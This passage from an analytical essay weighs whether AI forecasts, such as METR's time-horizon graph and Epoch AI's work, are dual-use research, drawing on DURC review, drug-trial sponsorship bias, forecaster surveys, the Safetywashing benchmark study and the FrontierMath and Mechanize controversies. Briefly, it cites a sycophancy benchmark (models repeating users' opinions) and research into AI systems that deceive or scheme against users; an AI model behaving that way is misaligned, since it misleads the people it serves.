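Two universities that review the same project would then reach opposite decisions with probability 2 × 0.32 × 0.68, or about 44%. If 20% of reviewers would call it DURC, the figure falls to 32%.

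Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed a two-day workshop in October 2024 at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy. Participants supported its goals but found its wording ambiguous and worried that institutions would interpret it very differently.

Greene and colleagues also asked their participants what percentage of current synthetic biology had the potential to be DURC. The experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100% and averaged 46%. The students' answers averaged 48% and varied less than the experts', despite the experts' greater experience.

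Journals have flagged far fewer papers than those estimates would suggest. Rappert reports that only three of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after the editors' agreement of 2003 went through an extra security review. The publisher of *Nature* identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, or about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. Some of the gap arises because the experts were estimating potential in one field while editors were looking for papers that needed action, but the difference is more than a thousandfold. Rappert traces the low numbers partly to the way reviewers identify and describe risks, and he notes that the official frameworks never specified how to weigh future benefits against future harms.

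### Reviews in AI research

AI researchers have tried some of the same methods. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who work on language technology, conducted between April and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. About 77% of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Almost a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Another 23% mainly tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 48 of the 256 people who opened the survey completed it, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

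Kaffee and colleagues then defined dual use by intention, as the malicious reuse of research or technology that its developers created without harmful intent. Their definition excludes both unintended harms, such as biased translations, and tools whose main use is harmful. Their paper includes a checklist to help authors think about misuse, and they hoped conferences would add it to existing ethics forms.

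Large AI conferences now routinely ask such questions. Since 2021, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has had authors fill in a checklist with questions about harm to society and about safeguards for models or data that people could easily misuse. Reviewers can also refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers. In its guidance, NeurIPS asks authors to mention a harmful application if there is a direct path to it, but they don't need to mention that a general improvement in training might help someone make deepfakes faster. This test of directness is much like the NSABB's, and it excludes most of the ways in which research speeds up AI in general.

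Grinbaum and Adomaitis go further and propose applying the DURC framework to large language models. They translate each of the NSABB's categories of dangerous experiment into an AI equivalent. For instance, research that defeats immunity corresponds to language models that outpace the tools for checking whether content is genuine. The translation is loose, but it at least concerns systems that someone could use to do harm, while a forecast of those systems is one step further removed from the experiments the framework was written for.

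### Applying the test to a forecast

METR's time-horizon graph would almost certainly pass a DURC-style review. Investors and AI companies could be expected to use it, but they can't directly make anything dangerous with a doubling time, and the graph contains no procedure that someone could follow with minor modifications. It could do harm only if it led people to spend more on AI or compete harder, this made AI advance sooner, and the lost time mattered for safety.

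It is also hard to say who would be misusing the graph. An investor who sees it and pays for a larger training run is acting legally and probably hopes to do some good. This isn't dual use under Kaffee and colleagues' definition, because nobody is acting maliciously. Forge's approach wouldn't easily cover it either, since it focuses on people who are able and willing to pursue bad ends. A race between AI companies could cause harm even if everyone involved had decent aims.

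If a reviewer widened the definition of dual use to include any research that contributes to harm through ordinary investment and competition, it would cover most business news, including company accounts, chip prices and reports of successful AI products, and would be of no use to the reviewer. Kaffee and colleagues cite the philosopher David Resnik's warning that an overly broad definition makes the risks unmanageable.

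Reviewers of an AI forecast would also disagree about what counts as harm, whereas everyone on a biosecurity board agrees that an epidemic would be bad. Many people want powerful AI to arrive sooner, and even Christiano's estimates of the effect of acceleration ranged from a net loss to a net gain. Since experienced biologists gave such different ratings when they agreed on what counted as harm, a panel on AI forecasts would probably agree even less.

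The NSABB's first remedy for the bird-flu papers would not work well for a forecast. The board wanted to publish the conclusions and share the methods only with selected experts. With a forecast, the same conclusion that could attract investors also warns everyone else. Epoch AI could brief governments privately and publish nothing, but then voters, smaller countries and independent researchers would lose the warning, and outsiders could not check the numbers. The leading developers would lose the least, because they can measure their own progress.

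The comparison works better for the technical material behind some forecasts, such as a scaling law or a detailed account of how an AI agent failed, which a developer can apply with little modification. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing details from METR's report on Anthropic's internal data, while allowing METR to publish the conclusions. This is close to what the NSABB first recommended in 2011. But Anthropic was deciding about evidence on its own models, whereas the 2026 life-science policy requires reviewers to have no conflict of interest with the research they review.

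Forecasters could also adopt the practice of repeated review. The American rules require scientists to keep reassessing their work, because experiments can surprise them and changing circumstances can make the results more dangerous. METR could not have known in March 2025 that Wall Street would study its graph, but it knew by early 2026, when it was deciding how to present new results. A reviewer at that point could have asked whether some of the detail helped developers more than the public, or whether a different headline figure would have misled fewer people. METR's concern about AI risk would not have settled either question, just as the flu researchers' concern for public health did not settle whether to publish their papers.

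## Comparisons of many studies: does the producer's purpose leave a trace?

Dual-use reviewers judge one paper at a time, by what other people could do with it. Comparing many papers might reveal more about the people who produced them. If company-funded drug trials turn out well more often than other trials, for example, the funding may have had an effect, though a single favourable trial is no reason to distrust the company that paid for it. Medical researchers have made such comparisons since the 1990s, and a few people have tried similar ones with AI forecasts and benchmarks.

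### Sponsored drug trials

In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues. The review combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

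The main results are risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means they were 27% more common in industry-sponsored studies than in others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
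| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

Lundh's team rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low and the evidence on harms as very low. They found no difference between industry studies and others in how well they randomised patients, followed them up or avoided selective reporting of outcomes. Industry studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). The team concluded that industry studies had a bias that the standard quality checks couldn't explain. According to the campaign group TranspariMED (2017), the team suggested that sponsors might influence results by how they framed the research question and by reporting favourable results selectively. The second suggestion seems to conflict with the team's finding on selective reporting, although a check of published papers can miss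 what a company left out.

These comparisons can't show whether a particular paper is biased. Suppose half of independently funded trials favour the drug. At a risk ratio of 1.27, 635 out of 1,000 industry trials would favour it, 135 more than if the rates were equal. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, 500 of the 635 would have favoured the drug anyway, and the comparison can't show which ones. The excess might also involve no bias, because a company that has seen early data on its drugs has good reason to pay for trials of the ones that seem to work.

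The direction of the difference can also reverse. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared 49 animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the independent studies. Yet the industry-funded studies drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 independent studies), though this difference could be due to chance.

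### Forecasters sorted by occupation

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They classed 62 of these as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (21) and 13 of the non-expert ones put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. They concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable. If so, there would be little hope of detecting anything subtler about a forecaster, such as a motive.

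Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace noted that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was justified, so an expert who gave a detailed argument could count as a non-expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

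Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also sorted the forecasters by field. The table gives the results for predictions made since 2000, from *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) researchers work specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | Predictions | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
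| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

These groups are very small, and the people in them made their predictions over a period of at least 12 years. A colleague of Grace's sorted them quickly, using what he knew of them and some online searching. Still, the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and AI researchers is large, and about 85% of AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did.

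Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offered three explanations. AGI researchers might be too optimistic about their own projects, as people usually are. They might know something others don't. Or people who already expected AGI soon might be more likely to enter the field. She tried to work out how each would affect the distribution of dates and found that all three fitted the data roughly equally well. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap as a probable upper limit on the effect of selection, so the effect could be as large as two decades.

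Forecasts can differ between employers even when every forecaster is honest, because people with different expectations may take different jobs. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect human-level AI in 10 years and half expect it in 30, and that 60% of the first group but only 20% of the second join AI companies. Company staff will then expect it in 15 years on average, and the other researchers in about 23. Nobody in this example changed their forecast after being hired, so an eight-year gap doesn't by itself prove that companies push their staff to exaggerate.

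### The panels of 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have larger samples and find much smaller gaps. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts for the Forecasting Research Institute: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute compared every pair of groups on the questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the groups may really differ in some cases, but not many. Individual experts still disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

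The Institute's results may differ from AI Impacts' partly because the Institute invited people to take part, whereas AI Impacts used predictions that people had chosen to make in public. Grace observed that people who publish predictions tend to expect AI sooner than people in surveys do. The heads of AI companies are an extreme case. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, far sooner than the median panellist would have said.

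The Institute's categories are also poorly suited to detecting a commercial motive. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group included people from Epoch AI, which sells consultations, as well as from think tanks that don't build or sell AI. Averaging over these mixed groups could hide a difference between, say, Anthropic's staff and RAND's.

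Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, recruited research and engineering staff from companies that develop or apply frontier models. They contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. After checking eligibility, they had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. They combined the last two groups in most of their analysis, which again makes it hard to see the effect of working for an AI company.

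They found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. For example, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of slow AI progress by 2030 at anywhere from 17% to 60%. The groups differed more about what would happen if progress was rapid. In that case, the median AI expert expected the US economy to be growing by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, and the median economist expected 3.5%. The gap could reflect the economists' knowledge of how slowly new technologies have spread as easily as the AI experts' enthusiasm for their field.

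Which group expects faster progress can even depend on the question. In the 2025 survey, when superforecasters and experts disagreed, the superforecasters predicted less progress 86% of the time. But in spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AGI in 2047, three years earlier than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

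By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a very large gap among 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, the gap doesn't show how experts and superforecasters differ in general.

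The Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could better test whether optimists choose to work at AI companies or the job changes people's views. It could check whether employees' forecasts were already optimistic before they joined or changed afterwards. Even a change after joining would be ambiguous, because new employees learn things outsiders don't know and also acquire shares in the company.

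### Testing what a benchmark measures

Employment is only a rough indicator of purpose, so another approach is to look for purpose in the work itself. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this with AI safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, a term they use for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. They reasoned that if more capable models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer can raise its models' scores without doing any safety work.

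They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. To do this, they took the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. That one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

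ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. The correlation ranges from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for reversed ones.

The table shows a selection of the results. Ren and colleagues adjusted every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

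| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
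| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test. The researchers considered anything below 40% low. With only 26 models, the individual figures are imprecise. For example, Chatbot Arena, another test of what people prefer, had a correlation of 62.1%, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 30% to 80%. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability.

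A benchmark's correlation with capability is evidence about what it measures, but doesn't reveal why someone built it. BBQ, a test of social bias, is one of the best examples. Its ambiguous version asks questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The other, easier version supplies the missing information. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous version and 76.8% for the easier one, although the same people made both for the same project. They included the easier version only for comparison, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety measure.

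The choice of formula can matter as much. Researchers use both the Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error to test whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On the same language benchmark, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with the calibration error. Someone who chose the Brier score may have done so only because it was more familiar.

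Ren and colleagues suggest that people accept work as safety research because a famous safety team did it, that companies want to look responsible, and that researchers describe their work as safety research to win grants. These explanations are plausible, but the correlations don't test them.

The correlations may also be out of date. They come from models such as Llama 3, and Ren and colleagues recommended checking them again as training methods changed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which came out the following year, would be a convenient capability score for a repeat of the test on newer models. Applying the test to METR's time horizons would be less informative. They measure capability, so the correlation should be very high whatever METR's purpose.

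### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence about a producer's purpose is worth:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the producer is safety-minded / probability if it isn't)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader starts with even odds that a forecasting organisation mainly wants to make AI safer. The organisation then publishes a report on compute trends. If a safety-minded organisation would publish such a report with probability 0.6 and any other with probability 0.5, the odds rise only to 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 0.55. The report is weak evidence because both kinds of organisation have good reasons to publish it.

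An organisation might instead make a binding commitment that requires a sacrifice, such as promising to withhold findings that would mainly help developers build stronger models. If a safety-minded organisation would do this with probability 0.3 and any other with probability 0.05, the commitment is six times as likely to come from a safety-minded one, and the estimated probability that the organisation is safety-minded rises from 0.5 to 0.86. The estimate would rise much less if the promise was easy to break or helped to attract donations, because other organisations would then be more willing to make it.

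In medicine, researchers can replace the guesses with measured rates, because most trials disclose who paid for them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. If both types of funding were equally likely at the outset, a favourable result would raise the probability that industry was the only funder to just 53%, while an unfavourable result would lower it to 29%. The unfavourable result is more informative because it is rare overall and less than half as common when industry is the only funder.

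AI forecasting has no comparable data. To measure these rates, a researcher would need a set of organisations whose purposes were already known, but people disagree about what those purposes are.

### Evidence from a whole record

Readers can judge an organisation by many reports instead of one. Ten reports that each multiply the odds by 1.2 would together multiply them by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which is as much evidence as the costly commitment provides. Readers could also consider which topics the organisation chooses, what it leaves out and how it presents its results. Someone judging Epoch AI by its whole record would be reasoning this way.

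What an organisation leaves out can be stronger evidence of its purpose than what it publishes. Suppose 90% of safety-minded organisations would discuss how their findings could speed up AI, compared with 60% of others. Finding such a discussion would raise the estimated probability that an organisation is safety-minded from 0.50 to 0.60, but finding none would lower it to 0.20. However, it is hard to know why something is missing. An organisation might leave out technical details because it worries about helping developers speed up AI, or because it sells research and a client paid to keep the details private.

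A producer's purpose can also show in how findings are framed. In the medical studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often when industry had funded the work. Readers could check forecasters in the same way, by comparing each headline claim with the data behind it, but they would have to allow for honest mistakes. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, although its question had asked them to predict how other people would judge the progress. It revised the report after readers objected, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show. The prompt correction suggests that the original wording was not an attempt to misrepresent how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, though it could look like one.

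Accumulating weak evidence also magnifies errors in the original guess. The table shows how an estimate of 0.50 changes under three likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is the number by which each report multiplies the odds.

| Likelihood ratio | After 1 report | After 10 reports | After 20 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

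Hardly anyone could say whether safety-minded organisations are 5% more likely or 5% less likely than others to publish a compute trend. Yet starting from even odds, after 20 reports the first assumption gives a 0.73 probability that the organisation is safety-minded, and the second gives 0.26. The calculation also assumes that each report is separate evidence. If one grant paid for all 20, they might be little more informative about the organisation than its decision to accept the grant.

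A reader who already suspects an organisation will probably choose ratios that confirm the suspicion. Armstrong and Sotala recommended judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who had made them, and the same precaution would help here. A researcher could remove the names from reports by AI companies, safety organisations and commercial forecasters, and ask readers to guess which kind of organisation had written each one. If readers couldn't do better than chance even with 20 reports from the same organisation, its critics and defenders would have to look for evidence of its purpose outside its forecasts.

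## A case report: the dispute over what Epoch AI is for

There is plenty of evidence about Epoch AI's purpose besides its forecasts. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, has discussed his motives in public, its main funder has published descriptions of several grants, and two of its founders have left to start organisations with nearly opposite aims. People who had read much of this still disagreed about whether Epoch was helping to make AI safer or speeding up its development.

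### The launch in 2022

Seven researchers announced Epoch in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about an AI catastrophe. The founders wanted to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, so that grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers could plan for it. They planned to collect data on past progress and use it to build forecasting models. They named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator, and one of its staff, Tom Davidson, advised them.

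Epoch's founders were addressing a community that cared about AI risk, so readers could easily assume that Epoch shared the concern. But in the announcement, the founders didn't call Epoch a safety organisation or promise that its work would reduce risk.

One reader asked how Epoch decided what to analyse and how to present it. The reader wrote that forecasts could inform people but could also get more people excited about building larger models. The Economist had already featured Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale".

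Someone from Epoch replied that staff had held three in-depth conversations about whether particular publications could do harm, and that none had led to a substantive change. In at least three other cases, Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The same person thought AI companies already had huge incentives to build larger models, and that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such things openly.

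Epoch was therefore reviewing its own work for information hazards from the start. Outsiders couldn't have learned this from its publications, because they never saw the projects it had dropped.

### A funder concerned about AI risk

Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $1.96 million in June 2022 and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It used the same category for a $6.9 million grant in 2023 and a smaller one for what it called Epoch's "worldview investigations". The grant descriptions mention trends, forecasts and economic effects, but not any effort by Epoch to reduce the risks.

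Sevilla later said that, as he understood it, Open Philanthropy mainly wanted evidence for its own models of AI progress. Two senior people there had praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress for that reason. This fits Luke Muehlhauser's statement that his grantmaking team took parameter values from Epoch's reports. A funder can pay for data to help it decide how much to spend on safety, even if the researchers who collect the data have no view on what the funder should do.

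### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, began as a pilot project funded by the investor Nat Friedman. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. OpenAI owns them and has access to all the solutions except those for a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch keeps to itself. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

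More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the FrontierMath benchmark. They signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email one another about the problems, so most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the January 2025 LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which The Decoder reported scored 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper that day, but many contributors still didn't know about it.

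Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments on the LessWrong post. He wrote that the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from revealing the company's funding and access until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch was therefore responsible for many mathematicians not knowing that any AI company was involved.

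People objected to the arrangement for different reasons. Some no longer trusted OpenAI's score. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The economist Paul Romer wrote of "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Neither objection depends on a view about whether AI is dangerous.

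Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI employee said the company hadn't used them to guide o3's development at all. Readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that even a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone would check it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had finished the holdout set and tested the model.

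The holdout set can only detect a large advantage. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and the other 50 are equally hard. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The model's score on the holdout set would have to be about 13 points lower, at 12% or less, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

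Other critics worried that FrontierMath would speed up AI development. A company with the problems and solutions can test hundreds of small experimental models and keep whichever training methods raise the score. It learns much less if Epoch tests only the finished model. The holdout set doesn't address this concern, because a real improvement in mathematical ability would raise the score on both sets of problems.

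One participant understood this concern but still thought FrontierMath was worth having, because informing the world was probably worth more than the time lost. He also thought the speed of progress once AI became very powerful mattered more than when that point arrived, and he wasn't sure FrontierMath affected that speed. His opponent agreed that the speed mattered more, but thought the benchmark informed too few of the right people to justify the lost time, especially as Epoch avoided discussing risk in public.

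Contributors also had a complaint that would stand even if FrontierMath had done no harm. Epoch did not tell them who would use their problems, so they could not consider this when deciding whether to contribute or what pay to accept. Some probably thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and might have refused to work for OpenAI. Others might have accepted lower pay because they thought they were working for a charity.

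### Mechanize

Another LessWrong user asked how Epoch expected to improve the world. The user argued that Epoch was telling investors how valuable AI would be, pointing out the bottlenecks developers needed to overcome and giving them benchmarks to aim for. Epoch's podcast had discussed AI replacing human workers within five to ten years without mentioning, as far as the user had noticed, that this might be dangerous.

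Sevilla answered that Epoch's managers had chosen not to talk publicly about risk or work on measuring it because they disagreed about how large it was, didn't want to alienate people who doubted it, and thought the evidence was too weak to write about. Some people had hoped that Epoch would first gain influence and then use it to warn the public, but he rejected that strategy. He also said that, to provide reliable evidence, Epoch was willing to publish work that plausibly sped up AI, such as FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training.

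A later reader called the original question "extremely prescient". In April 2025 Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all from Epoch, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data so that AI could learn to do people's jobs. Besiroglu and Erdil had worked on the correction to DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that their goal was now to automate all work, and that they estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the world's total wages.

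The founders expected this to make people much richer. Besiroglu said that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in jobs that AI couldn't do, and that people whose wages fell could have other income, such as dividends and welfare payments. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called him a traitor. Someone else wrote that his move more or less confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to the development of advanced AI. Epoch reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some took as approval.

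On the Effective Altruism Forum, critics felt that money meant for AI safety had helped train people who were now trying to speed AI up. Epoch had raised money there in early 2023 to cover its work until September 2025, and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. One reader asked whether an organisation whose views had changed should offer to return unspent money. Another wondered whether, by that principle, a careers charity that had since decided to focus on AI would also owe refunds.

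Epoch's defenders replied that it had never claimed to be a safety organisation. They said it had set out to study AI progress, and its donors had received the research they paid for. They added that the founders of Mechanize had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI catastrophe, so a worried funder could have asked more questions. Some defenders doubted that Mechanize would matter much, because very ambitious start-ups usually fail. One investor in the company said he was more worried about AI companies trying to build superhuman researchers than about AI that was useful to the economy. A critic answered that Mechanize's simulated workplaces would help develop both.

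The defenders have the stronger case about what Epoch promised, since its launch announcement offered data and forecasts. The critics have a reasonable complaint about the impression Epoch gave by recruiting and raising money in a community concerned about AI risk. But the founders' departure is weak evidence that Epoch's research had been serving AI developers, because people can learn a lot about AI in a job and then use it for something their employer never intended.

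### What Sevilla believes

The announcement also drew attention to Sevilla's views, which he had described at length. He put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humans overall at 15%. He worried that a few people would gain too much power or that humans would gradually lose their influence, but he wasn't very worried about a violent takeover by AI. He had become more sceptical of AI risk, partly because of how society was reacting to AI and how gradually the technology was developing.

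On balance he favoured somewhat faster development. He wanted his relatives and friends to live long enough to benefit, and thought a ten-year delay could make a big difference to the health of the older ones. He called this selfish. In one hypothetical, he said he wouldn't wait 100 years to reduce the risk from 15% to 1%, since nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then, but he would seriously consider it if the risk fell a hundredfold. He didn't think this was the actual choice, and he called his beliefs brittle.

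Sevilla stressed that these were his personal views. He said that some of Epoch's staff were very worried about AI and others were sceptical, and that the sceptics tended to be more outspoken. He was staying at Epoch and had turned down opportunities to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch's work was better for the world.

Readers then argued about whether Sevilla was trying to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. One said that this was a sincere motive, though not his only one, and that he disagreed with other people mainly about how to do so. A critic replied that he gave the risk so little weight that it didn't seem to affect his choices or Epoch's. The first reader answered that someone can care about two things and still refuse to give up a large amount of one for a small amount of the other.

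Others thought the question was partly confused. One reader suggested that Sevilla simply thought it was good for people to understand AI better, and hadn't started from a particular catastrophe he wanted to prevent. Another pointed out that humans losing influence, which Sevilla worried about, is an existential risk by some people's definition, and that critics were drawing strong conclusions from a thread of 10 to 20 sentences.

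They had the same statements to go on, and Sevilla had been unusually frank, but they still couldn't agree. More statements probably wouldn't have helped much, because they disagreed about what counts as an existential risk, whether slowing AI would reduce it, and how much someone has to sacrifice for a goal before it counts as a motive. An Epoch chart of training compute would leave far more room for disagreement than Sevilla's own statements did.

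### "Decidedly neutral"

Sevilla set out Epoch AI's position in *What is Epoch?* (June 2025). Epoch's mission is to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading, in the belief that people who know more will make better decisions on average. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will ultimately benefit society, and the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on the question. It will take on projects that advance AI or slow it down, provided their main purpose is to improve public understanding.

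Epoch AI is neutral about whether faster AI progress is good. It says that some of its projects, including FrontierMath, may help to advance AI, but that this isn't their goal.

Epoch's rule depends on a project's purpose, whereas dual-use review in biology mostly ignores researchers' aims. Epoch also judges its own purpose. FrontierMath would pass whether it sped up AI by a day or a year, as long as Epoch had mainly wanted to inform the public. Sevilla had described Epoch as accepting "some tradeoffs", which suggests there is a limit, but the published rule doesn't include one.

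A LessWrong reader challenged the belief behind Epoch's mission, that better information leads to better decisions, by asking why three of Epoch's own staff, who knew far more about AI than most people, had made such a terrible decision. Besiroglu and his colleagues presumably thought it was a good one. Their choice shows that people can agree about the data and still want very different things, which limits how far better forecasts can settle arguments about AI.

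The essay also mentions Apollo Research, the other organisation that came out of Epoch. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, left to start Apollo, which studies whether AI systems might deceive or scheme against the people using them. Anyone who treats Mechanize as proof that Epoch exists to speed up AI would also have to explain Apollo.

Epoch's readers are just as varied. Sevilla said that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both relied heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagreed with their perspectives. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted very rapid progress and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them such a race with China leads to disaster.

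### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can still check who pays Epoch, who can use its work and what it has agreed to keep private. These facts can show what pressures Epoch is under and whether it keeps its promises, though they don't prove what it is for.

**Funders.** As of November 2026, Epoch AI listed these grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
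|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data-centre tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
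| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch add up to $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. The October 2026 grant is nearly as large as the previous eight combined. Epoch would probably have to shrink a great deal if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, so it has a strong reason to stay useful to a funder that filed its early grants under AI risk.

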